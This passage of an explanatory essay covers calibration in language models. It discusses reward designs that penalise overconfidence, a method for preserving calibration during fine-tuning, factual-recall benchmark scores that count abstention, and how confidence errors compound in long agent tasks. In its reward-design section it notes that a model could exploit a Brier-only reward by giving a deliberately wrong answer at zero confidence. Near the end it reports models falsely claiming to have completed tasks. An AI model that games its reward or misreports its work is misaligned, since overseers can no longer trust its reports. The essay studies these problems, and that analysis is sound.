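Reinforcement learning can have the same flaw as the benchmarks. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model loses nothing by overstating its confidence. A developer can instead ask for a confidence q with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

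Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss causes a similar problem. An answer with an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong and given with a confidence of 0 would get 0.

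Another approach tries to preserve calibration that a model already has. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that calibration error reached its minimum early in training or fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally. They saw this in two image classifiers and in Llama3-8B, a language model that they fine-tuned on science questions. Their method works as follows:

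1. Stop training at an early point, chosen on validation data, and save a frozen copy of the model.
2. Average the frozen copy's features for each class, giving more weight to examples it classifies well.
3. Continue training with two extra penalties. One grows as the predictions move away from those of the frozen copy, and the other as they move away from probabilities based on similarity to the class averages.

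The researchers report better calibration than competing methods on image classification and on multiple-choice questions with three language models of about 8 billion parameters. Multiple-choice questions have a fixed list of answers, so the results don't show that the method would work for free text.

Such gains may not carry over well to new subjects. A calibration reward trains a model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy only on the training questions. The model could learn to state 0.8 for trivia answers that are right 80% of the time, then also state 0.8 for tax answers that are right half the time. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration only for in-distribution data. It also requires the loss to be near a minimum on each test set separately, which is plausible only if the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. Temperature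 scaling for image classifiers also lost much of its benefit under severe distribution shift. A developer therefore needs labelled questions from the intended use to check whether the stated confidences match accuracy there.

### Wrong answers and abstention in current models

The benchmark company Artificial Analysis scores factual recall as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0. The best score in its results was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September. On a revised question set from October, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so it doesn't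 explain the latest rise.

The most accurate model is not the one with the best net score. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers are wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" of 11%, meaning that 11% of the questions it fails to get right have wrong answers instead of partial answers or refusals. Together with the net score, this implies that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. If neither model changed its behaviour, their scores at different penalties would be roughly:

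| Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 would suit a user who can check every answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon would suit one who can't. The hallucination rate alone would be a poor basis for choosing, because a model can lower it by declining nearly every hard question. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%.

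Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when asked factual questions without access to sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. These tests measure how often models answer and how often they are wrong, but not whether answers given with a stated confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

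### Confidence in long tasks

Small errors in confidence matter more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps to complete a task. If a task has 100 independent steps that must all be right, a 99% chance of getting each step right gives a 37% chance of completing the task, while a 98% chance gives 13%. A model that estimates 99% when the true figure is 98% would be extremely well calibrated on single questions, but the same error nearly triples the estimated chance of completing this task.

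Steps in a real task depend on each other. An agent that sees a test fail can fix the mistake, which makes success more likely than the calculation suggests. But a wrong assumption early on can spoil all the later work, even if each later step follows correctly from it. High confidence in each step is therefore weak evidence that the final result is correct.

Direct measurements of calibration over whole tasks are scarce, but evaluators have seen related problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on long research problems. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet Anthropic judged the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. Anthropic was judging the model's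 research, not comparing its stated probabilities with outcomes. Anthropic did find progress on a simpler failure, with Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

Agent benchmarks often have the same incentive problem as factual ones. In SWE-bench, models try to fix software and are scored on whether the fix passes a set of tests. An agent that reports it could not find a fix gets no credit. A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs is stricter about errors, and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. But if declining the task also earns nothing, an agent still can't gain by admitting that it is unsure.
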